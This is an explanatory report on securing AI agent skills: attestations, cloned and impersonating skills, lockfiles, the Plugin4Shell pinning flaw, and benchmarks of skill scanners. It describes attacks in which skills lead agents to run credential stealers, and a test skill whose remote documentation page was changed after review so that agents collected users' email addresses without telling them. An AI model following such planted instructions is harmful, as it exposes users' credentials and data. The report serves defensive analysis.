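In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of a Python library from Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. PyPI had made attestations generally available only a month earlier. The first malicious releases had valid attestations because they came from the project's own release workflow, which the attackers had compromised. The attackers uploaded later releases with a leaked API token, and those had no attestations.

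The attestations on the first batch were accurate, since the Ultralytics workflow had produced the files. An installer that required a valid attestation from that workflow would have accepted the first batch and rejected the second. Nesbitt writes that this difference let investigators separate the token uploads from the workflow releases. The attestations did not protect users who had installed the first batch, but they helped establish which part of the project the attackers had reached.

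The second batch also shows that trusted publishing protects a project from stolen tokens only if the project revokes the tokens it no longer needs. Ultralytics' workflow could publish without a token, but a leaked token still worked.

A missing attestation is a warning sign only if the project normally provides one. Most files in a registry may have none for harmless reasons, and PyPI's rules allow a publisher to add an attestation after the upload. The installer therefore needs a record that the project always publishes through a certain workflow, and has to treat any file without an attestation from that workflow as a failure.

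### Publishing and verifying quarterly-report

Suppose Northgate publishes quarterly-report through a registry that works like npm. It registers its repository, `northgate/skills`, and its workflow, `release.yml`, as a trusted publisher. When an employee releases version 1.0, the workflow packs the skill's folder into an archive, computes the archive's hash and writes a SLSA provenance statement. It gets a ten-minute certificate from Sigstore, signs the statement, and uploads it with the archive. A customer's installer can then make these comparisons:

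| Evidence | Value for quarterly-report 1.0 | What the installer compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the archive | `7c1e…` | The hash of the archive it downloaded |
| Source repository | `github.com/northgate/skills` | The repository the customer has approved |
| Commit | `4f2a…` | The commit that a reviewer read, if there was a review |
| Build workflow | `release.yml` | The workflow the customer expects for releases |
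| Identity in the certificate | `release.yml` in `northgate/skills` | The repository and workflow in the statement |
| Time of signing | 10:04 on 3 November 2026 | The ten minutes in which the certificate was valid |

If someone replaced `backup.py` on a mirror, the hash would differ. If a thief uploaded a new version with a stolen password, the attestation from `release.yml` would be missing. A copy of the skill from `north-gate/skills` could have a valid attestation of its own, and only comparing its repository with the approved one would reveal it. An installer that skipped this comparison and displayed "verified" would make the copy look as trustworthy as the original.

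Every check would still pass if an intruder had changed the workflow or if Northgate itself were dishonest. If the customer has confirmed that Northgate controls the repository, the attestation is good evidence that the upload line came from Northgate's repository. It doesn't show who owns the "company backup server" or that the customer agreed to send reports there.

### Names without an owner

Some skills direct agents to names that nobody had registered when the skill was written. On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered the npm package name `react-codeshift`, which no package had ever used. According to Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, a language model had invented the name, and people had copied it from skill to skill until it appeared in 237 GitHub repositories. His package was empty, but it began to receive downloads,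 some from agents following the skills' instructions.

Web addresses carry the same risk. Authors often write an invented address into an example and assume nobody will use it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found such addresses in 349 skills and 359,000 GitHub files, which redirected visitors to scam sites.

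A signature would not help in either case, because an honest author would have signed the skill with the dangerous name inside it. The reviewer has to check who owns every package and server that a skill mentions, as well as who published the skill. TechRadar reports that Zenity Labs found hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

### Borrowed authority

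A publisher can also falsely claim to be official. A user called zaycv published an entry on ClawHub under the name `clawhub`, which posed as the registry's own tool for managing skills. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, the company discovered the campaign on 2 February 2026 and the entry disappeared the next day, but a variant called `clawdhub1` was still active and had been installed nearly 100 times. A registry could prevent this by reserving its own name and controlling which skills are labelled "official".

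A skill can just as easily appear more popular than it is. The security company AIR tested this with a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which offered to build web pages with a Google design tool. Its only harmful action was collecting the user's email address. AIR proposed the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like (The Hacker News, 2026). The maintainers accepted it after a few days. Anyone who looked up the skill then saw the repository's stars, which users had given to a collection of 156 other skills.

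### Cloned skills

The largest known case of impersonation began on 2 July 2026, when an attacker created a GitHub organisation called `getpaperclipai` to imitate `paperclipai`, the home of the popular AI tool Paperclip. The attacker copied the whole Paperclip repository, including its skills. By 5 July the copies were on skills.sh, though they were still harmless. On 11 July the attacker added setup instructions that made agents download and run a program that steals credentials.

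That day the six cloned skills had a total of 46,600 installations, and the most popular was eighth on the registry's trending list. By 2 August the whole family had passed 1.7 million installations. Zenity Labs warns that this is not the number of victims, because one user can install several skills and many of these skills referred to one another. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

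The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that July, and defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. Zenity's account suggests this was partly because the main skill files described legitimate tasks, while the harmful command was in a secondary file that the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip. In the skills, the attacker also called their own copy the "only supported" way to install the software and warned agents against using the genuine npm package.

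A signature requirement alone would not have stopped this campaign, because the attacker controlled `getpaperclipai` and could have signed everything under that name. Users would have needed to know that the real organisation was `paperclipai`. They could have found this out, for example, by following a link from the tool's own website instead of searching a registry.

A second campaign, which AIR calls TrojanPony, targeted users of coding agents. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises AIR's report of 26 November. Since July, an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills such as `ponytail` and `andrej-karpathy-skills`. The copies installed a Windows program that steals passwords. They also kept the originals' features, so users had little reason to distrust them, according to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷*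 (2026). Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars in total, and the researchers suspect that someone inflated the number.

Each copy contained a genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++, validly signed by its makers. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious file that the attacker had placed in the same folder. The signature covered only the updater, so a tool that checked the updater alone would have found nothing wrong. A signature over the whole skill folder would cover both files, but in this case the attacker would have signed it.

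AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malware on 26 November, but not all of them were malicious skills written by the attacker. Of the 487, 413 were forks, copies that GitHub users or automated accounts had made and that remained after the original account disappeared. Another 51 were connected with a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, and three offered fraudulent desktop applications. Zahn notes in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one copy was still on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

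Impersonation on this scale is not unusual on GitHub. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) found more than 800 malicious repositories posing as skills or as servers for the Model Context Protocol, in a wave that peaked in April. These repositories appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. One fake repository can be the source of listings in several catalogues, so several listings are not necessarily independent confirmation.

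### Repository takeover

The remaining 20 repositories in AIR's count belonged to a real developer, Akagi201. The attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to these repositories, one of which had 3,300 stars. A user who carefully checked the developer's name would have found that it was genuine.

An attacker can also take over an abandoned repository. Many registries link to a GitHub address instead of storing the skill. If the owner gives up the account and somebody else registers the name, the old address can lead to the new owner's files, while the listing keeps its installation count and reputation.

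AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, says that 925 skills already in use "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" in this general way, through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. The figures come from a one-sentence summary of AIR's earlier work, and it is unclear from that summary whether criminals took over the skills or AIR did so as a demonstration. Just before that, AIR describes "seizing control" of more than 26,000 agents with its own test skill. The 134,000 may therefore be agents that an attacker could have reached, and the figure is not a count of people harmed.

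Provenance helps with some takeovers. GitHub gives each repository a permanent ID, so a new repository that reuses an old name has a different ID. An installer that recorded the ID at first installation could refuse an update from the new owner. This check would not detect an attacker who stole the existing owner's token and used it to change the source code, because the project's usual workflow would then build and sign the result.

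### Which skills carry signatures

Package registries have made attestations fairly easy to produce, mostly by creating them automatically for authors who use trusted publishing:

| Registry | Trusted publishing | First support for attestations | Automatic creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | July 2025 | April 2023 | With trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab |
| PyPI | April 2023 | November 2024 | With PyPI's standard GitHub tool for trusted publishing |
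| RubyGems | December 2023 | November 2024 | When publishing from GitHub with RubyGems 4.1 |

Skills started with weaker checks. According to Snyk, in February 2026 anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, which required neither code signing nor a security review. NVIDIA includes a signature file in the skill folders it releases. Other publishers could do the same today, since Sigstore can sign any kind of file and GitHub has a service for storing attestations.

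The Agent Skills standard has no field for these signatures, so an agent that implements only the standard has nothing to verify. Each agent's maker decides whether to add signature checks, and a company that relies on signed skills should test whether its agent checks them by altering a file in one and trying to install it. The default matters, and it varies among older package tools. Debian's installer accepts only packages with a valid signature from the archive, while RubyGems checks its older author signatures only when the user adds an option to the command.

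Users who check attestations themselves may not understand them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) paid for interviews with maintainers, security researchers and people who install packages. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports that words such as "provenance" and "attestation" needed explaining, and that a status mark alone did not tell people what had been verified. Designers turned the findings into a style guide for registries. In November 2026 PyPI became the first registry to apply it, redesigning its project pages and adding a separate security tab. Part of the redesign was separating attestations about publishing from those about building, the distinction that mattered for `paperclip-ai`.

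The interviews also found that most users care more about a package's usefulness than its security. Many people who install skills are not developers and are even less likely to open a security tab. An agent that checked a skill's repository against an approved list before every installation would protect them without requiring them to read anything, as long as someone at their company had listed the right repositories.

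## Checking that the reviewed version is the one that runs

Even if a company has confirmed who published a skill and an employee has read and approved its files, the approval covers the files only as they were on the day of the review. The agent may use the skill for months, and during that time the publisher, a thief with the publisher's password or another program on the same machine can change the files. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The attacker who cloned the Paperclip skills in July 2026 exploited it by adding malicious instructions about six days after the harmless copies appeared on skills.sh.

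A company can compare hashes to confirm that the files in a skill's folder match the reviewed version. Content that the agent fetches from elsewhere while it runs the skill needs other safeguards.

### Hashes and lockfiles

The reviewer first downloads one exact version of the skill and runs a program that hashes every file in it, including the scripts and reference files. The program then combines the results into one hash for the whole folder:

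*T* = *H*(*p*₁, *H*(*f*₁), *p*₂, *H*(*f*₂), …, *p*ₙ, *H*(*f*ₙ))

Here *H* is the hash function, each *f* is the content of a file and each *p* is its path, with the files in alphabetical order by path. The formula includes both paths and contents, so *T* changes if someone edits, renames, adds or deletes a file. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different folders with the same *T*.

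If the reviewer approves the files, the program saves their hashes in a lockfile, a list of the exact versions the company has accepted. An entry for quarterly-report might look like this:

```text
skill      quarterly-report
source     github.com/northgate/skills
commit     4f2a…
reviewed   5 November 2026

SKILL.md                   a91d…
references/layout.md       03be…
scripts/backup.py          e6c4…
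scripts/build_tables.py    58f0…
whole folder               d27b…
```

On each machine, the installer fetches the commit named in the lockfile, hashes the files it received and stops if any hash differs from the recorded one. It should repeat the comparison later, because files can change after installation. When the publisher releases a new version, the installer keeps the old one until a reviewer has read the changes and updated the lockfile. The reviewer needs to see the old lines as well as the new ones, because one new line can alter what the old ones do.

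The hashes must come from the copy that the reviewer read. If a program generates the lockfile from whatever is installed, it may record a malicious skill as approved, and every later comparison will succeed. The company should also keep the lockfile where the agent can't write to it. Otherwise, a malicious skill could cause the agent to change both a file and its recorded hash.

Some catalogues identify a version by a label, a branch or a tag instead. None of these is a reliable pin, because an author can reuse a label, a branch moves with each new commit, and a repository's owner can move a tag to another commit. A commit's identifier is itself a hash, which Git, the program that manages the repository, computes from the files and their history. GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line tool therefore recommends pinning a plugin to its full 40-character commit hash, and describes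 such installations as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves". (A force-push overwrites a repository's history.)

Most repositories still use SHA-1 for these identifiers. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and Git now detects that known attack. A lockfile that also records SHA-256 hashes does not depend on that detection.

### One company's lockfile

In *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe setting up a lockfile at Workloft, which runs its own AI agents. They had read reports of cloned coding skills that used developers' access tokens, and their agents hold such tokens. The main machine had 60 skills, plugins and local Model Context Protocol packages, and no check covered all the files in any of them. Each night, a script now compares every file with the lockfile in about six seconds and sends the staff a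 list of any files added, removed or modified.

To test the script, Alfred and Bob tampered with skills in seven ways. For example, they added a line to one skill's instructions and edited another file without changing its size or timestamp. The script caught all seven changes and gave the right result in three ordinary cases, such as a night when nothing had changed. An older scan, which looks only at files such as an agent's standing instructions, caught none of the seven. Any edit changes a hash, so the test mainly confirms that the script reads every file. It doesn't measure how well the staff judge a reported change.

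The script also labels suspicious changes, such as a new skill whose name differs from a popular skill's by no more than two letters. Nine of the 60 approved items would have been labeled if they were new, mostly because their documentation mentions an access token, so Alfred and Bob attach the labels only to alerts about a change.

The nightly check sends alerts but doesn't block anything. An agent could use an altered skill for most of a day before the alert, and could go on using it until someone acted. Software that compares a skill's hash just before loading it would prevent this. Checking 60 items takes six seconds, so the comparison should take about a tenth of a second per skill.

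### Waiting before an update

Workloft's script blocks approval of a changed skill for 14 days unless someone overrides it and gives a written reason. The delay gives other people time to discover a malicious release first.

A waiting period helps only if someone discovers the malicious code before it ends. A one-day wait would have protected users from the Paperclip attacker's two PyPI packages, which defenders caught within hours, but not from the same attacker's skills, which stayed up for three weeks. A company that waited 14 days and then updated without reading the changes would have installed the malicious version about a week before its removal.

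Waiting also delays security fixes. A company that held back every update for 14 days would have received Sigstore's fix for its signature checks on 6 December 2026, three days after attackers could read about the flaw in the public advisory.

Exempting security fixes from the waiting period is risky if nobody checks that they really are security fixes, because an attacker can also call a release an urgent fix. A reviewer can often check a skill update by reading the change, because SKILL.md is meant to be short and most updates will alter only part of it. A waiting period is more useful for the large software libraries that a skill's scripts import, since few companies will read those in full.

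If every user waited to install new releases, fewer people would be running them and noticing problems. Researchers and automated scanners can still examine a release without installing it, and a registry can do so before anyone else receives it. The Hacker News' *WordPress Blocks Six Backdoored WP Connect Plugins Before Malicious Releases Go Live* (2026) reports that WordPress, the maker of a popular website builder, stopped malicious plugin releases before they reached users.

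### Plugin4Shell

A pin protects users only if the installer checks that it received the pinned version. On 17 September 2026 AIR announced that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not make this check. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

All four agents install plugins from marketplaces that can pin each plugin to a reviewed commit. AIR found that the agents asked Git for the pinned commit and then installed whatever they received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make Git supply different files, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned commit.

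The missing check takes about one line of code. After Git has put the files in a folder, the agent compares the commit there with the pinned one and stops if they differ. The check has to be in the agent because the agent fetches the files after the marketplace has supplied the pin. According to AIR, a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub. But that would exclude other hosts the agents support, and it would not protect users of Gemini CLI.

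To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, for example by stealing an account or by taking over an abandoned repository, as in AIR's earlier research. The attack works without any action by the user only when automatic updates are on, although AIR calls it "zero-click". According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's command-line tool updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a trusted folder. It updates plugins from other marketplaces automatically only if the user or the company has turned this on.

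The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline are agents that ran vulnerable software, not known victims. AIR also has a commercial interest, since it offers a marketplace and a filter that it says the flaw did not affect. But OpenAI's changelog for the repaired version of Codex provides outside evidence for the flaw itself, since it includes "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts".

| Agent | First fixed version | Public evidence |
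|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June 2026; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The list of changes includes the new check; AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None known | AIR reported no fix in September; no announcement found since |
| Gemini CLI | None | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not repair it |

Copilot's status is the least certain. On 27 September, its changelog had no entry about checking the commit. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes*, which collects GitHub's announcements, shows none for the releases of 25 to 28 November either. GitHub may have added the check in a release between those dates, or without announcing it. Anthropic's notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes but do not mention the commit check.

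Google is retiring Gemini CLI and moved its consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June. Anyone still using Gemini CLI will have to switch or accept that its pins are unreliable.

AIR told all four companies about the flaw in June, but by 18 September none had published a security advisory. The flaw also had no number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A company that uses advisories and CVE numbers to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to hurry.

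People who use Copilot or Gemini CLI can turn off automatic updates, hash the installed plugin folder and compare the result with a hash of the copy that a reviewer read. This would expose a substitution even if the agent reported the right commit. The check has to happen before the agent uses the plugin, since a hook or script in the plugin could otherwise run first.

### A web page that changed after review

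An agent's behaviour can also change while every file in the skill stays the same. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with `brand-landingpage`, the test skill it had placed in a popular marketplace. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examined the file, which was still on GitHub in September.

The skill's instructions were to get Stitch, Google's design tool, working first, to treat an online documentation page as the authority on how to do so, and to install anything missing without bothering the user with the details. The documentation link at the end of the file led to a site with "stitch" in its address, but AIR, not Google, controlled the site.

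After the skill passed review and the scanners AIR tried, AIR changed the page. Agents that followed the new version collected the user's email address. The skill's hash would have matched throughout, because AIR had not changed the skill's files.

Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written the same instructions. Stitch's programming tools were new and changing, so it made sense to send the agent to the latest documentation. Many users would also be glad not to deal with the installation. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer who didn't know Google's real one was unlikely to notice.

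Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that AIR advertised the skill on Instagram and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. Outsiders can confirm only part of this. Hoppe found the proposal to add the skill, the marketplace's review and the skill itself on GitHub. These show what the skill told agents to do and that the maintainers accepted it. The figure of 26,000 comes only from AIR, and the record of who opened the page would be on AIR's own server.

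AIR later described this as seizing control of the agents, which overstates what the skill did. AIR could have put more harmful instructions on the page, but the experiment doesn't show how many agents would have followed them.

### Content that a hash does not cover

An agent's behaviour depends on both the files in a skill's folder and whatever the skill causes it to fetch at run time. A reviewer reads the files and perhaps follows the links, but sees only what the links return on the day of the review. A matching hash later proves that the files are the same, but the fetched content may be completely different.

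*R* includes more than documentation. The Moltbook skill regularly downloads new instructions, and many skill scripts install the latest version of a library rather than a fixed one. A company can pin either kind of skill and still run text or code that nobody there has seen.

The simplest remedy is for the author, or the company that installs the skill, to copy the documentation into the skill's folder and remove the link. The reviewer can then read everything the agent will read, and the hash covers it all. But the copy goes out of date. For a tool as new as Stitch, old instructions might fail within weeks, or make the agent install a version with a known flaw. Each update also needs another review, and the author may not have the right to redistribute someone else's documentation.

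A skill can instead keep the link and record the hash of the remote file. The installer downloads the file and rejects it if its hash differs from the recorded one. Web browsers can already check scripts from other sites this way. The check works well for files that should never change, such as a numbered release of a library, but badly for ordinary web pages, where a new date or advertisement changes the hash. Blocking the page after every harmless edit would soon make the skill useless.

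Hashing also requires software to compare the hashes. The Agent Skills standard has no field for the hash of a remote file, and an expected hash written in SKILL.md does nothing if the agent opens the page with its ordinary browsing tool. The model might be told to compare the hashes itself, but it could skip that instruction like any other in a skill.

The strictest option is to forbid remote instructions, so that a skill may fetch data such as exchange rates but not directions for the agent. A reviewer can enforce part of this by rejecting any skill that sends the agent to a web page to learn what to do. That would have stopped `brand-landingpage`, but also legitimate skills for new software. The rule is harder to enforce while the agent is working, because a page of exchange rates can also contain instructions, and the model may follow them. Network limits can keep the agent from opening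 unapproved sites, but not from following instructions on an approved one.

For most companies, bundling is the best default for instructions, because a skill that fails due to old documentation does less damage than one that follows new instructions from a stranger. Hashes suit programs and libraries, which usually have fixed releases. A company can't review live data in advance, so it should allow it only where the task needs it.

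Hoppe recommends that people write their own skills. This removes the outside author, but a home-made skill that sends the agent to someone else's documentation still depends on that page, just as a third-party skill would.

### Pinning quarterly-report

With the lockfile above, Northgate could not replace `backup.py` unnoticed, even if it kept the label `version: "1.0"`. The installer would reject the new file until someone had read it. If the backup server's address is written in `backup.py`, the hash fixes the address too. But if the script looks up the address on Northgate's website each time it runs, Northgate could redirect the reports without changing any file. The reviewer should therefore ask for the address to be in the script. Even then, the server could pass to a new owner, who would receive every later report while all the hashes still matched.

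## Inspecting a skill before installing it

A matching hash shows that the agent is running the files a reviewer approved, but someone first has to decide whether to approve them. Few companies have time to read every script and reference file in every skill their employees want, so many use a skill scanner, a program that examines a skill's files and reports anything that looks dangerous. In some tests the best scanners catch more than nine in ten malicious skills, but they also flag many legitimate ones. Because malicious skills are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false.

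### How scanners work

The narrowest method compares files with a list of known malware. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-checking service, offers agents an add-on that can block a file whose hash exactly matches one on its list. Such a match is rarely wrong, but any edit to the file changes its hash and prevents a match.

Pattern rules cover more. The scanner searches every file for text that often appears in attacks, such as a command that reads a file of cloud passwords. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* lists 64 patterns in 16 categories for SkillSpector, the company's free scanner. Rules are fast and give the same result every time. However, a rule that flags commands for reading a password will flag both a skill that needs the password to log in and one that steals it.

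Data-flow analysis can sometimes distinguish malicious skills from legitimate ones. The scanner starts at a sensitive source, such as the password file, and follows the value through the script's variables and functions to see whether it reaches a network request. This works only for programming languages the scanner supports. It also fails when a step is an English instruction in SKILL.md for the agent to move the data.

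Some scanners use a language model to judge whether a skill's actions fit its description. The model may flag a calculator that contacts a server, since a calculator has no reason to do so. But using a model makes a scan slower and more expensive, and the model's answers can vary. It also bases its judgment partly on descriptions and comments that the skill's author wrote.

### MalSkills

*MalSkills* combines all of these methods except the list of known malware. It is designed to catch attacks spread over several files. In the paper's example, each file could pass for ordinary technical support. SKILL.md contains instructions for the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a configuration file adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it.

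The scanner first collects every security-sensitive operation in the skill, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting a server. It finds the explicit ones with 2,665 rules for ten programming languages. A language model then looks for operations the rules missed, including those described only in prose. The model is instructed to report facts with line numbers and give no verdict, which is meant to make a reassuring description less likely to affect its output.

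Next, the scanner builds a graph that links each operation to the file it came from, the things it acts on and the data that passes between them. Ordinary program analysis traces the data through Python, JavaScript, Java and Go code. The model fills some of the gaps, for example by recognising that "API key" in SKILL.md and a variable named `token` refer to the same secret. In the diagnostic skill, the graph connects the credentials file to the upload.

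Finally, the scanner searches the graph for known attack patterns, such as a secret that flows to an outside server. The model then uses a summary of the relevant part of the graph to classify the skill as malicious or not.

The test set contained 100 malicious skills from reported attacks on ClawHub and 100 popular legitimate ones. *MalSkills* caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged five legitimate ones. The false alarms came mostly from installation steps, scheduled tasks and web-scraping examples. Many of the missed attacks relied on persuasive documentation, such as advice to download something from another site.

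The researchers also tested the scanner with one component removed at a time. Without the model's final judgment, the scanner caught 82 malicious skills and flagged 49 legitimate ones. Without the rules that find operations, it flagged no legitimate skills but caught only 27 malicious ones. Removing the model's search for extra operations reduced detections by one, and removing the attack patterns changed nothing. On this test, the rules supplied nearly all the evidence, and the model used it to judge whether a skill was malicious. The malicious skills were all publicly known and fairly explicit, so the model's search may matter more for subtler attacks.

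The results above are for GPT-5.3-Codex, and they varied a lot with the choice of model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 the scanner caught 70 malicious skills and flagged 14 legitimate ones, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it caught 95 and flagged 24. All three models are older than today's best.

### SkillGate

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and the sources of its skills. The program intercepts the usual installation command and has to scan quickly because the user is waiting. It can also check skill text that arrives through the Model Context Protocol during a session, which lets it examine some text as it loads, when an earlier review may be out of date. A web page that the agent opens with a built-in browsing tool does not pass through SkillGate, so the program would not have checked the page that AIR changed.

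SkillGate first searches the skill for 530 patterns. If none match, the skill passes. Otherwise, SkillGate extracts the text around each match, 500 characters on either side, and sends up to 20 excerpts to a language model, GPT-5.4 mini. The model labels the skill safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. By default, SkillGate blocks a skill labeled malicious with a confidence of at least 0.7. It holds a skill labeled suspicious for human review if the confidence is at least 0.5, and only warns the user if it is lower.

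The test used 1,500 real skill files from public repositories and 150 malicious files that researchers wrote by hand. Averaged over three runs, SkillGate caught 76.9% of the malicious files and flagged 1.13% of the legitimate ones, or about 17. Two thirds of the files matched no pattern and never went to the model. A check took 0.8 seconds on average, and the model processed 77% less text than if it had received every file in full.

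| Method | Malicious files caught | Honest files flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patterns alone | 90.0% | 27.1% |
| Model reads every file in full | 80.4% | 1.76% |
| SkillGate: patterns, then model reads excerpts | 76.9% | 1.13% |

The model dismissed about 389 of the 406 false alarms from the patterns, along with about 20 real attacks. Most of the remaining false alarms involved base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Attackers use it to hide commands, but it also appears in ordinary examples in technical documentation. Because the model was inconsistent, the number of false alarms ranged from seven to 24 between runs.

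Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know that SkillGate is in use. But its patterns are public, and 15 of the 150 malicious files already matched none of them, so SkillGate passed those files without sending them to the model.

### Twelve set-ups on one test

*MalSkills* and SkillGate were each tested by their own designers on different skills, so their scores can't be compared directly. Guo and colleagues tested ten other scanners, in 12 set-ups, all on the same skills. They used the 3,944 malicious skills in MalSkillBench (unrelated to *MalSkills*) and 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which they treated as legitimate.

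| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Honest skills flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, without model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, without model | 28.7% | 13.7% |
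| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | 18.6% | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 21.5% |

No set-up caught most of the malicious skills while flagging fewer than 15% of the honest ones. Skill Security Scan flagged honest skills more than twice as often as malicious ones. VirusTotal's false-alarm rate was very low, perhaps partly because the 4,000 honest skills had already passed ClawHub's VirusTotal screening.

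The results depend heavily on the kind of attack. A language model generated 3,214 of the malicious skills to cover many techniques, and only 703 came from real registries. On those 703, VirusTotal's detection rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, because most delivered conventional malware. A company that tested scanners only on recent attacks would therefore have ranked VirusTotal near the top, even though it caught only 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials.

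Attacks written as prose instructions were harder to catch than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in prose. It detected only 35.8% of attacks in which a skill made the agent put biased or false content in its answers.

Guo and colleagues also tried pairing scanners built for ordinary software packages with detectors built for prompt injection. When an alarm from either tool was enough, some pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged nearly every legitimate one. When both tools had to flag a skill, some pairs raised almost no false alarms but caught 5% of attacks or fewer. They explain that a tool that examines only the code or only the prose can't compare both with the skill's stated task, and combining the results of two such tools doesn't make that comparison either.

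### One scanner, many scores

Cisco's free scanner appears in five of these studies, and its results vary widely. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 80 malicious and 60 honest skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 public collections, including MalSkillBench, into a set of 9,740 skills.

| Study | Setting of Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills caught | Honest skills flagged |
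|---|---|---:|---:|
| *MalSkills* | With GPT-5.3-Codex | 96% | 23% |
| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4 mini | 93% | 37% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No model, any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With Qwen3 8B, a small model | 85% | 67% |
| Yang and colleagues | No model, medium alerts and above | 47% | 17% |
| Guo and colleagues | No model | 36% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | With GPT-5.4 mini, critical alerts only | 18% | 0.7% |
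| Wang and colleagues | No model, high alerts and above | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Much of the variation comes from how serious an alert had to be before the researchers counted it. Wang and colleagues also gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction file, so it had no scripts to examine. Readers can therefore learn little from a detection rate unless they know the settings and test set used.

Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words in skill files. The best one flagged 9.4% of honest skills when the training and test skills came from the same collections, but 62.4% when the test skills came from collections it had not seen. It still caught 95.6% of malicious skills in the unseen collections. It had apparently learned the style of particular collections and treated unfamiliar honest skills as malicious. A scanner could likewise flag honest skills that a company writes in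 its own house style, so the company should test the scanner on skills it already trusts before relying on published figures.

Even the labels in these tests are uncertain. Wang and colleagues discarded 34 skills because they were labeled malicious in one source and benign in another.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. None of the 12 set-ups above did this well. The share of its alarms that are right also depends on how many malicious skills there are to find:

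share of alarms that are right = *dm* / (*dm* + *fh*)

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate, and *m* and *h* are the numbers of malicious and honest skills. The table applies the formula to two of the earlier surveys and counts a skill as honest unless the researchers confirmed that it was malicious.

| | Liu, Chen and colleagues | Snyk's survey |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skills | 98,380 | 3,984 |
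| Malicious | 157 | 76 |
| Honest | 98,223 | 3,908 |
| Correct alarms | 0.90 × 157 = 141 | 0.90 × 76 = 68 |
| False alarms | 0.05 × 98,223 = 4,911 | 0.05 × 3,908 = 195 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 141 / 5,052 = 2.8% | 68 / 263 = 26% |

About 3% of the same scanner's alarms are correct in the larger collection, compared with about 26% in Snyk's. For half its alarms to be correct in the larger collection, the scanner could flag only about one in 700 honest skills. At SkillGate's measured rates, about 10% of alarms would be correct in the larger collection and 57% in Snyk's. Alarms look more reliable in SkillGate's own test because 9.1% of the files in it were malicious, a larger share than in either collection.

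These percentages matter most to a registry, which might have to check thousands of alarms. A company that wants to install 100 skills would get about five false alarms from the same scanner, and one person could read those skills in a day.

A clean scan is also some evidence that a skill is safe. In the larger collection, about one skill in 630 is malicious, compared with about one in 6,000 of those that pass the scan. The second figure assumes that attackers have not kept adjusting their skills until they pass.

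False-alarm rates from a test may not hold in a real registry. *MalSkills* scanned 150,108 public skills and raised 620 alarms, of which 400 were correct. If the scanner had flagged 5% of honest skills, as it did in the test, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms instead of 220. The honest skills in the test were popular ones, which may install software and run commands more often than the average skill. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the scanner missed.

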